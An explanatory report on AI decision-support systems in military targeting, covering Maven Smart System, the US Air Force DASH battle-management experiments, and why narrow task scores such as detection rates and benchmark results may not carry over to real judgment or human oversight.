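# Machine superiority in narrow tasks, general reasoning, and human oversight of military decision support

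## How decision support systems enter the choice of targets

Armed forces use software to help decide what to attack. Programs search satellite pictures and drone video for weapons and vehicles, propose some of them as targets, and work out which aircraft or gun could reach them soonest. Machines now do better than trained staff at some well-defined tasks of this kind. A person still accepts or rejects the result, and much of the case for using such software in war depends on how much that person can notice.

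An *AI decision support system* is software that analyses data and offers detections, target nominations or plans, which a person may accept or reject. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war, counts such systems among the most widespread military uses of AI. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* lists satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals as typical inputs. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, noted that armies commonly use the output to identify people and objects, match weapons to targets and estimate harm to civilians.

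The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* defines an autonomous weapon by two "critical functions", selecting and attacking targets by itself. The definition doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. The same tank-finding program could label a tank on an analyst's screen or steer a drone into it, but only the drone counts as an autonomous weapon, because nobody chose that tank. The ICRC wants new binding rules for autonomous weapons, but for decision support it mainly asks states to apply existing law. US policy is also less extensive on decision support than on autonomous weapons.

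### One vehicle through the targeting cycle

The *targeting cycle* is the series of steps by which a military finds a possible target, checks and approves it, strikes it, and assesses the result. In its manual on joint targeting, the US Department of Defense (2018) divides the work into six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the damage. Staff may run several steps at once or go back to an earlier one.

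Suppose a satellite photographs a long, heavy truck with a covered load outside a small town. The truck might be a missile launcher or a rig for drilling wells. A computer-vision model (a program that has learned from labelled pictures to find objects in new ones) marks it as a transporter erector launcher, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile. The US Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* lists launchers, towed guns, radars and ships among the objects that such models detect for that US Army formation. Detection is a *specified task*, meaning that people have fixed its inputs, permitted outputs and measure of success in advance. Here, people chose where to point the satellite and which kinds of object the model should find. If the truck is a drilling rig and rigs are not on the list, the model can only leave it unmarked or mislabel it.

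An analyst then has to decide what the truck is. The software can bring up radar returns, intercepted radio traffic and older pictures of the same spot, and the analyst judges whether they support the label. At this point the analyst may show *automation bias*, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, by following wrong advice or missing something the machine did not flag.

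If satisfied, the analyst nominates the truck by proposing it as a target and opening an electronic folder for the intelligence, the coordinates and the legal notes. Software can fill much of the folder and rank the truck against other candidates. Deciding whether the truck is worth attacking takes *general reasoning*, which means working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, including which facts matter and whether the task as set is the right one. Under the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, a target matters only as far as it enables something that the commander needs to affect. The launcher may have no missiles left, or it may be better to follow it back to its depot.

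*Target vetting* checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. Intelligence agencies outside the unit might ask how old the pictures of the sheds are, or whether anyone has seen the truck drill a well, and they can use software to search the archives. Under US joint doctrine, vetting is optional. The commander asks for it when a target carries a high risk of mischaracterisation or may serve civilians as well as soldiers. The US Department of Defense advises against vetting every target, because that would overstretch the agencies and draw effort away from the risky ones. The agencies' answers do not restrict the commander's authority to attack. A strike can therefore go ahead without the check most likely to reveal that the truck is a drilling rig, and that check tends to happen only if somebody already has a doubt.

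Every target must pass a legal review. Officers, advised by military lawyers called judge advocates, decide whether an attack would comply with the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's own limits on when it may fire) and the commander's guidance. Software can instantly compare a target's position with the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places. But the law protects a clinic that opened last month even if nobody has added it to the list. Trained staff also estimate the civilian harm that each possible weapon would cause, and in some countries they use software for the calculation. The US manual does not allow the decision to rest on such an estimate alone.

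The commander then approves the attack, refuses it or changes it. By this stage the machine may have supplied a ranked list of the aircraft, missiles or guns in range that could be used against the truck. If the expected harm to civilians exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

During the strike, sensors track the truck and software updates its position. The people in charge of the engagement keep checking what the truck is and who is near it, since a bus pulling up beside the sheds could change the decision. Afterwards, software can compare before-and-after images, and people judge whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it. The early assessment confirms that the weapon hit and estimates the damage, so destroying a drilling rig mistaken for a military vehicle would look like a success.

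The Air Force distinguishes deliberate targeting, in which planners have enough time to put a target into a scheduled plan, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that turn up too late to schedule. A truck that may drive off within the hour falls under dynamic targeting, which US forces run as a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The legal duties stay the same, but according to the joint manual, staff may know such targets in less detail before they strike. Coordination and approval may shrink much further when one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon.

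In the truck's case a *human is in the loop*, meaning that no strike happens until a person approves it. With a human *on the loop*, the system proceeds by itself and the person can only intervene. An on-the-loop version would assign a drone to the truck and send it, while an operator watched with the power to call it off. If the operator were distracted or unsure and did nothing, the drone would hit the truck, whereas the in-the-loop system would not strike without approval.

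We can't tell from either phrase how much the person knows. *Human oversight* is a person's ability to understand, question, correct or stop what a system recommends before harm is done, so it requires more than an approval step. The ICRC warns that a commander who attacks solely on the basis of the system's output becomes "a human rubber stamp". Several people handled the truck, but if the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all worked from a folder that began with the same mistaken label, their agreement adds little assurance. Similarly, the ICRC warns that when several software systems feed into one decision, an error in one can cascade through the rest.

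### The three legal duties

Whoever decides on the attack must follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions under international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war (ICRC, 2017). Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets out these rules. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but the ICRC holds that the same rules exist in customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

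*Distinction* means that a force may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions: its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A missile launcher will normally meet both conditions, but a drilling rig will not unless, for example, the enemy is using it to dig a bunker. A correct label is therefore not enough to establish that an object is a military objective, because that also depends on its use and the circumstances. The Protocol requires an attacker who is in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, to presume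 that it still does.

*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A program can estimate that a given bomb would kill four people in the sheds, but there is no agreed unit for weighing four lives against one launcher, and the law does not set a ratio. The judgment also depends on the wider fight, because destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a city offers a larger advantage than destroying one that has broken down.

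*Precautions in attack* are duties of effort. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, give effective warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. AI may have its greatest effect on what counts as "feasible". If searching last week's imagery takes ten seconds, skipping the search is harder to excuse. But if the software also identifies ten times as many targets, each one may get less checking than before.

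The ICRC insists that people must make these determinations and answer for them, because the law binds the people using the system, not the system itself. It also suggests that armed forces build software to recognise protective emblems or track where civilians are and alert troops to them, and it thinks careful use of such tools could improve compliance with the law. It worries that AI may be unreliable in war, because AI works best with clear goals and representative data, while war involves uncertainty, deception and enemies who deliberately change their habits.

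### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes as "an AI-based decision-support system". It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and first used to apply computer vision to drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over and still builds the software.

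The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used demonstrations, interviews and Palantir documents to reconstruct how Maven Smart System works. According to its paper *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system's inputs include drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals, written documents and the positions of friendly forces. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to it in 2024. Much of the system's benefit comes from fetching and sorting data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

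The operator works from a map and live video on one screen. When a vision model finds a possible target, a yellow box appears around it. The operator can confirm or correct the label, select the target, and see which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, how far away each is, how much fuel it has and how long it would need. A recommendation algorithm ranks the options. The operator picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

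Since late 2024 Maven has also included a large language model, a general-purpose program that reads and writes text. Users can question the data in ordinary language and ask for a *course of action*, a plan that sets out which forces do what, when and with which weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can have the system list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. The model was Anthropic's Claude until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to order its suppliers to remove it. Public information about the language features is less complete than information about the map. Some of it comes from Palantir's own demonstrations, including one from 2023 that showed functions the company was still planning.

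In all of these accounts, analysts validate Maven's labels, the request passes up the chain of command, and a human user orders the strike. Klare is guarded about this review, writing that officers "supposedly" review every target. Procedure, more than engineering, keeps Maven from giving the order itself, since detection, weapon selection and the order already run through one interface. Maven also cannot check a fact that is missing from all its sources. If every map it uses shows a building as a barracks, Maven will display a barracks even if the building now has another use.

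The best-known measure of Maven's value comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. This is an enormous saving of labour, even allowing for the difference between practice targets and a war. CSIS adds that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgment, but the figures it offers cover speed and headcount, and don't show whether the smaller cell makes more or fewer mistakes. During the same exercises, soldiers noticed that one algorithm became less accurate when the weather changed, and had the developers improve it.

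Maven has spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. By May 2025, Maven had more than 20,000 users. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September, after the air campaign against Iran had increased demand. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands the following month, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). NATO allies also use it.

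Most of those 100,000 people probably never choose a target. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. The Pentagon also wants to connect its logistics and supply chains to the same data. The user count shows how many people now get their picture of events from one piece of software, but not how many of them approve strikes or how long they spend on each.

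## Tasks on which machines have outperformed people

A contest between a person and a machine has a clear winner only when both do the same specified task, with the same inputs and scoring. Predicting which prisoners will reoffend after release meets these conditions. A researcher can give the same files to a parole officer and a formula, ask both for a yes or a no, and count the mistakes a few years later. Whether an army was right to attack a particular bridge is much harder to score, because nobody can observe how the war would have gone without the attack.

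### Prediction, dogfights and drone races

Machines outperformed people at some tasks long before modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert judges each case, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts by fixed rules. He reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and reoffending. In almost all of them, the formulas did at least as well as the experts. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found the formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average. More experienced experts did not close this gap. The formulas were clearly better in between a third and a half of the studies, the experts were clearly better in a sixth at most, and the rest were close to a tie.

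Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency, since experts often judge the same facts differently at different times. Meehl also described when an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula has correctly predicted every week that a certain man will go to the cinema, but today the expert learns that he has broken his leg, which the formula has no way to take into account.

The best-known military contest was AlphaDogfight, a set of simulated air combat trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final, in August 2020, software from a small company called Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. The simulation left out much of what makes a real dogfight difficult. The fights were one against one, at close range and with guns only, and the simulator gave the software its opponent's exact position, which a pilot in a real dogfight has to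 work out by looking. The software also favoured head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid pilots to practise because of the risk of collision.

Later air combat tests used real aircraft but did not produce a comparable score. In 2023 DARPA and the US Air Force flew an AI-controlled X-62A, a modified F-16, against an F-16 with a human pilot. They announced that the flights were safe and successful but did not say who won. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing had an AI agent fly a Gripen E fighter in long-range practice engagements, and they did not publish a win rate either.

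Autonomous drones have beaten human champions in physical races. In a study published in 2023, a University of Zurich drone called Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, using its own camera and onboard computer. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology with one forward-facing camera beat three former world champions in a knockout competition in Abu Dhabi. These results are stronger than those of AlphaDogfight, which took place in a simulator, because the software had to cope with real air, blurred images and imperfect motors. However, the organisers had set out the gates, and the drones only had to fly through them in order as fast as possible.

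### The DASH experiments

A battle plan has no objective score, so somebody has to judge whether it would work. The US Air Force tried to do this in three experiments in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The human contestants were mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a screen during a fight.

Each experiment focused on one decision from the Transformational Model, an Air Force framework that breaks command into separate decisions. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the model has 52 decisions, 13 of which fall under battle management. Software teams built a tool for the chosen decision in about two weeks at an unclassified office in Las Vegas, while battle managers tested it and pointed out problems.

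**DASH-1**, in April 2025, tested software that proposed possible, permissible and desirable actions for a given thing on the battlefield, such as striking or jamming an enemy launcher, or rescuing or resupplying a friendly unit. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, gives the Air Force's own account. Crews first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Their average decision time fell seven-fold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews had managed alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

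The crews always did the unaided run first, so practice may explain some of their improvement in the second scenario. Practice alone is unlikely to have made them seven times faster.

**DASH-2** followed in July and covered "match effectors", the step of choosing the best available weapon for a target that has already been identified. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned this into the widely repeated figure of 400 times faster. The arithmetic is right, since the tools produced 1.25 plans a second and people produced one every 320 seconds. But Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster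 and produced thirty times as many. He didn't explain the calculation, so the size of the reported speed advantage depends on the source.

The accounts also differ on quality. Claude said that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. Both statements can be true if the people also made many mistakes, but the Air Force did not publish the human error rate. One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70 percent of the time, and Ohlund said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. This is a fair point in favour of software, since retraining a whole profession of battle managers would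 take much longer.

Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent of those were valid, the commander would have 210 usable options for each problem, mixed with 90 faulty ones. The tools ranked their suggestions and often gave reasons, so nobody would have to read all 300. But the eight seconds do not include the time a person needs to notice an error in the top-ranked plan, such as reliance on the wrong sensor.

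A reporter who watched part of DASH-2 also found limits on both sides. The tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. The battle managers had to use Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, and one of them, Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He thought this was a reason to want the software, because it could suggest options that would not have occurred to him. I find that — 

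given how many unfamiliar systems a battle of this kind involves — a good argument.

In DASH-3, which began in September 2025, participants from the United States, Canada and Britain had to write whole courses of action. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 percent for the best AI tool. Ohlund said that the machines were up to 90 percent faster, which would cut 19 minutes to about two, and that they could produce a plan in under a minute. His team saw no hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language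 models tend to produce.

Most of the reservations come from Ohlund himself. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, gave them an hour, and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but not space, naval or electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. But the group mixed junior and senior people, Ohlund told SIGNAL Media (*Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*). They also used unclassified approximations of their usual classified networks and data. So the 48 percent comes from people doing an unfamiliar job with unfamiliar equipment, and a practised joint staff might do much better.

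People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of orders and spreadsheets, including the odds that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. But the company behind the winning tool had first put the data into a common format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. Working out what a briefing means is a large part of planning, and human developers did some of that work for the software before timing began. In a real operation, somebody would have to do it again whenever the orders or the data changed.

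The 97 percent is also the score of only the best tool. Six companies and an in-house Air Force team took part, and the Air Force did not publish the other scores. The top score tends to overstate a tool's ability, because luck helps decide which tool comes first. Suppose seven tools were equally good, each producing a valid plan 80 percent of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each. By luck alone, the top tool would score about 90 percent on average. Luck of that size cannot explain the gap between 48 percent and 97, so the winning tool almost certainly beat these people on these problems. But a typical tool may have done far worse, and a fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. An air force that wants to buy the winner should test it again on new problems.

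In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley does not say how many plans the judges scored or how they decided whether a plan was valid. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays manually. One participant, First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine plans as "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from but not perfect. A plan can presumably count as viable and still need a lot of work.

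Writing courses of action is one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's battle management scheme. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use and that he saw them as components of a larger command system rather than replacements for planners.

The Air Force began joining the three steps from the 2025 series in May 2026, in a two-week experiment called MASH that linked tools made by different companies. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* reported that analysis was still under way, although Ohlund said the early results again pointed to much faster decisions. Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking the week before and could now complete five or six in that time. This is one participant's estimate, and his team had also had a week to learn the job.

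Another DASH took place in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured each run with and without the new tools, but gives no scores. The rules of engagement changed during the scenario, and Ohlund said that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems would test a planner better but will be harder to score, because reasonable officers may disagree about which of two plans is better. The percentage of valid plans will therefore be less useful to commanders than it was in DASH-3.

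### Twenty people against two thousand

The claim that about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 has much weaker support than the DASH result, which had a baseline run and a score. It comes from a short passage in Probasco's 2024 paper, which is about how the XVIII Airborne Corps and its suppliers developed the software. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise. The passage compares the corps's "performance" with that of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which dealt with targets that had to be hit quickly, but it gives no measure of performance, such as targets per hour or minutes per target.

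The headcounts may not cover the same work either. Probasco writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, which could include people elsewhere who supplied it with intelligence. At least 21 companies helped build Maven, and their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. Counting everyone who supported the 2003 cell but only the people in the room in the later exercise would exaggerate the reduction in staff. The comparison also credits Maven with the effects of everything else that changed over about two decades, including better satellites and communications.

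People have stated the claim more firmly as they have repeated it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, write that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that "had required 2,000 personnel" in 2003, and cite only the 2024 paper. CSIS places the same result in exercises held in 2023 and 2024. Sparing analysts the work of gathering data could easily reduce the number of people needed by a great many, but nobody has published a measurement that would support a factor of 100.

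The corps did not succeed immediately. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a test in the summer of 2020 in which a program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the corps' first experiment that August did not go especially well. The later success also depended on operators, who, Probasco reports, switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy falling.

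### Recognising vehicles in pictures

People did better than Maven in the only image recognition comparison with public numbers. Tech Brew cites US military testing in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, as of 2024, against about 84 percent for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. These figures cover only Maven's vision models, whereas the staffing claim covers the whole Maven Smart System. A unit could therefore save a lot of labour with a detector that is less accurate than its analysts, as long as the analysts catch its mistakes.

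A detector's hit rate, the share of targets it finds, doesn't show how many of its detections are wrong. If a program searches for ten tanks among 1,000 other vehicles and finds six, its hit rate is 60 percent. If it also mislabels 2 percent of the other vehicles as tanks, 20 of its 26 detections are wrong. The 2024 figures appear to be hit rates, which don't measure false alarms. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in drone video from Somalia were wrong. Because that figure and the 2024 figures measure different things, they can't show whether Maven improved in between.

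The Maven Smart System has probably improved since 2024. CSIS writes that its performance has risen dramatically, but CSIS gives no new accuracy figure, and no later head-to-head test appears to be public. Developers can also retrain the models quickly. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that Maven's algorithms were poorly suited to snow and tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it processes in use. The Americans gathered new pictures, had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, and began to find Russian vehicles.

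Progress has been less even on drones that must recognise targets by themselves. Manson says that the Pentagon adapted Maven's algorithms to look for Chinese warships and that they sometimes recognised a destroyer, but she describes target recognition on these drones as unsuccessful overall so far. She attributes much of this to late software, rivalry between offices and the difficulty of fitting one program to many kinds of drone.

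A test on a fixed set of pictures also doesn't measure the machine's greatest advantage, which is that it can examine every picture collected. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. No army has that many, so without a 60 percent detector, most pictures would go unexamined. Even the early, unreliable Maven was sometimes useful. Kraus writes that during an American raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

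### Who defines the task

All these contests reward speed, correctness or both on a task that somebody else has defined. The MASH experiment is a clear example, and Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes what each of its tools receives. The first tool takes a target and recommends what to do about it. The second takes a list of possible effects, such as destroying the target or jamming it, and ranks the weapons that could achieve them. The third takes the chosen pairs of effects and weapons and adds whatever else the attack needs, such as tankers or escorts.

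Suppose the target is the covered truck outside the small town, and it is really a drilling rig. The first tool could recommend destroying it as a missile launcher, the second could pick the nearest suitable aircraft, and the third could add a tanker and a safe route. Judges using the DASH-3 standard might well call the plan viable and tactically valid, because the aircraft would arrive on time and hit the truck.

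Human staff also work this way. A battle manager who receives a target usually takes it as given, and an officer planning the tanker route does not recheck what the truck is. In a headquarters, however, someone further up or down the line may ask why anyone would park a missile launcher there, a question that earned no credit in the experiments.

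## Why a high score on one task may not carry over

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence. Developers can produce almost any level of skill by building their own knowledge of the task into a program, or by training it on so many examples that little in the test is new. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks from limited experience and limited built-in knowledge.

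Suppose two programs each plan tanker routes correctly 97 times in 100. One learned from two million solved routes, the other from a manual and twenty examples. An air force that only needs such routes can treat the programs as equals. If an enemy introduces a new missile that closes the usual air corridors, the second program is more likely to plan good routes, but nobody could tell that from the scores. The DASH tools are more like the first program, since engineers spent about two weeks fitting each one to a single decision.

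Skill that comes from large amounts of training data is still useful. If a detector finds launchers reliably after training on 100,000 of them, a commander has no reason to care how it learned. Problems start when the task changes and people keep trusting the old score.

Chollet also designed a test to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the newest version, which replaces the grids with small unfamiliar games. The player gets no instructions, has to discover what counts as winning, and scores higher for using fewer moves. These games are still very different from war, but they resemble it more than a planning exercise with a written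 briefing does.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the objection that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. This seems right about the test, since speed at solving coloured-grid puzzles is at best indirect evidence about judgment on a battlefield. But the distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one doesn't depend on the puzzles.

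### When the data changes

A detector learns whatever features separate the labelled examples its developers supply. If every launcher in those examples is shown from the side, those features may include the gap under the chassis, which is not visible from directly overhead. This kind of difference between training and use, called distribution shift, can make a detector fail even if it did very well on its original test.

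An experimental Air Force targeting program failed this way in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, it performed well when the sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. It then received data from another sensor, which was used to look for several missiles from almost straight overhead. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, estimated that the program was correct about 25 percent of the time, though its stated confidence was 90 percent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong," in remarks that Air Force Times repeated in 2026, and blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

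The 25 percent is one general's rough figure for an experimental program, and today's detectors are probably better. Both the angle and the number of missiles changed, so the test can't show which change lowered performance. The 90 percent is more worrying, because an analyst might well rely on it.

A detector usually computes its confidence from the same features it uses to choose a label. In one common design, it scores the picture against every possible label, then scales the scores to add up to 100 percent. The resulting percentages show how far one label scored above the others. A picture unlike anything in the training data can still give one label a high percentage, so the analyst may get no warning. Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar pictures, but they cannot test it on every kind.

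Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, traces Maven's problem in Ukraine to training data from the American war in Afghanistan. Retraining helped once people had noticed the problem, but a subtler mismatch could last much longer. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl gives a hypothetical but plausible example of software that looks for threats in the way people walk. It might flag a civilian who has a disability or uses a walking aid, because too few people in its training data move like that. An analyst who shares the assumption built into the software about how a harmless person walks may not notice the mistake.

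### How common the targets are

A detector can become less trustworthy simply because real targets have become rarer, even if it recognises every kind of object as well as before.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier detects 90 percent of real targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. It examines 1,000 objects in each of two places.

| | Half the objects are targets | 2% of the objects are targets |
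|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 500 | 20 |
| Real targets flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Other objects flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Flags that are right | 450 of 475, about 95% | 18 of 67, about 27% |

If *p* is the share of objects that are targets, the share of flags that are correct is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). At the second location, harmless objects outnumber targets 49 to 1, so a 5 percent error rate on them produces more flags than the targets do. To bring the share of correct flags there back to 95 percent, developers would have to cut that error rate to about 0.1 percent. They could require stronger evidence for a flag, but the program would then miss more real targets.

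People who build a test set have good reason to include many targets, since 20 launchers are too few to measure how well a program recognises them. A real town may look much more like the right-hand column. The share of targets can also fall during a campaign. If an air force destroys most of the launchers in the first fortnight, the lorries and drilling rigs are still there in the fifth week, and a larger part of what the detector flags will be harmless. An analyst who learned early on that the flags were nearly always right would then trust them too much, although the software had not changed.

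### Facts that never reach the system

A program can only use what is in its input. Suppose two covered trucks look the same in every picture and give off the same signals, but one is a launcher and the other is a drilling rig that a farmer watched at work last week. If what the farmer saw is not in the data, the program has to treat the trucks alike, however accurate it is. More pictures of the same kind won't help. Meehl's formula for predicting cinema visits had the same problem, because it had no way to account for a person's broken leg.

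The Air Force may have met a mild version of this problem in DASH-2, when some plans relied on the wrong sensor for the weather. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, expected that for the foreseeable future a person would have to check whether each plan was viable or needed something more. A tool could make this mistake because it ignored the weather report or because it never received one. The first problem calls for a better algorithm, and the second for a weather feed.

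The consequences can be far worse when the missing fact concerns who is inside a building. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* links the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 to outdated target records. It also reports that targeting experts have proposed having software compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This check would take few resources and would address the right problem by giving the system more information, but it would miss any change too recent to be on the map.

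A person who has doubts can telephone someone or ask for a fresh picture. A program can do this only if its designers made a request for more information one of the permitted outputs. If the task ends with a label or a ranked list, the program may have no way to make that request.

### When the score replaces the aim

Developers tend to measure what they can check. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that current reasoning models can automate work where they have enough knowledge of the field and exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. An analyst can check in seconds whether a yellow box surrounds a launcher, but nobody can check in the same way whether destroying the launcher brought the end of the war closer.

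So a count or a percentage stands in for the real aim. This does little harm as long as the two rise together. But people who try hard to raise the measure will also find ways of doing so that do nothing for the aim, and the harder they try, the less a high score means. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

The Foundation kept the official test puzzles in Chollet's own benchmark secret, but they closely resembled the public ones. A developer could therefore have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the reasoning behind the solutions that passed an automatic check. After millions of rounds, little in the secret test would be unfamiliar. The Foundation believes that something like this raised scores on the first two versions of the test, whether or not anyone intended it.

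Its evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3. The prompt contained grids of numbers and did not name the benchmark or mention any colours. The model's written reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on such puzzles. It doesn't show how much of the score came from that training, and the Foundation accepts that these models can also do some real reasoning about new problems.

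An air campaign can strike many targets without stopping the enemy's attacks. The United States and Israel began large-scale attacks on Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. By July, Adm. Brad Cooper, who led the American command for the region, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted". In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz.

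Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that armed forces mainly use targeting systems to generate as many valuable military targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether striking more targets faster leads to victory. Feldstein thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were then surprised by the result.

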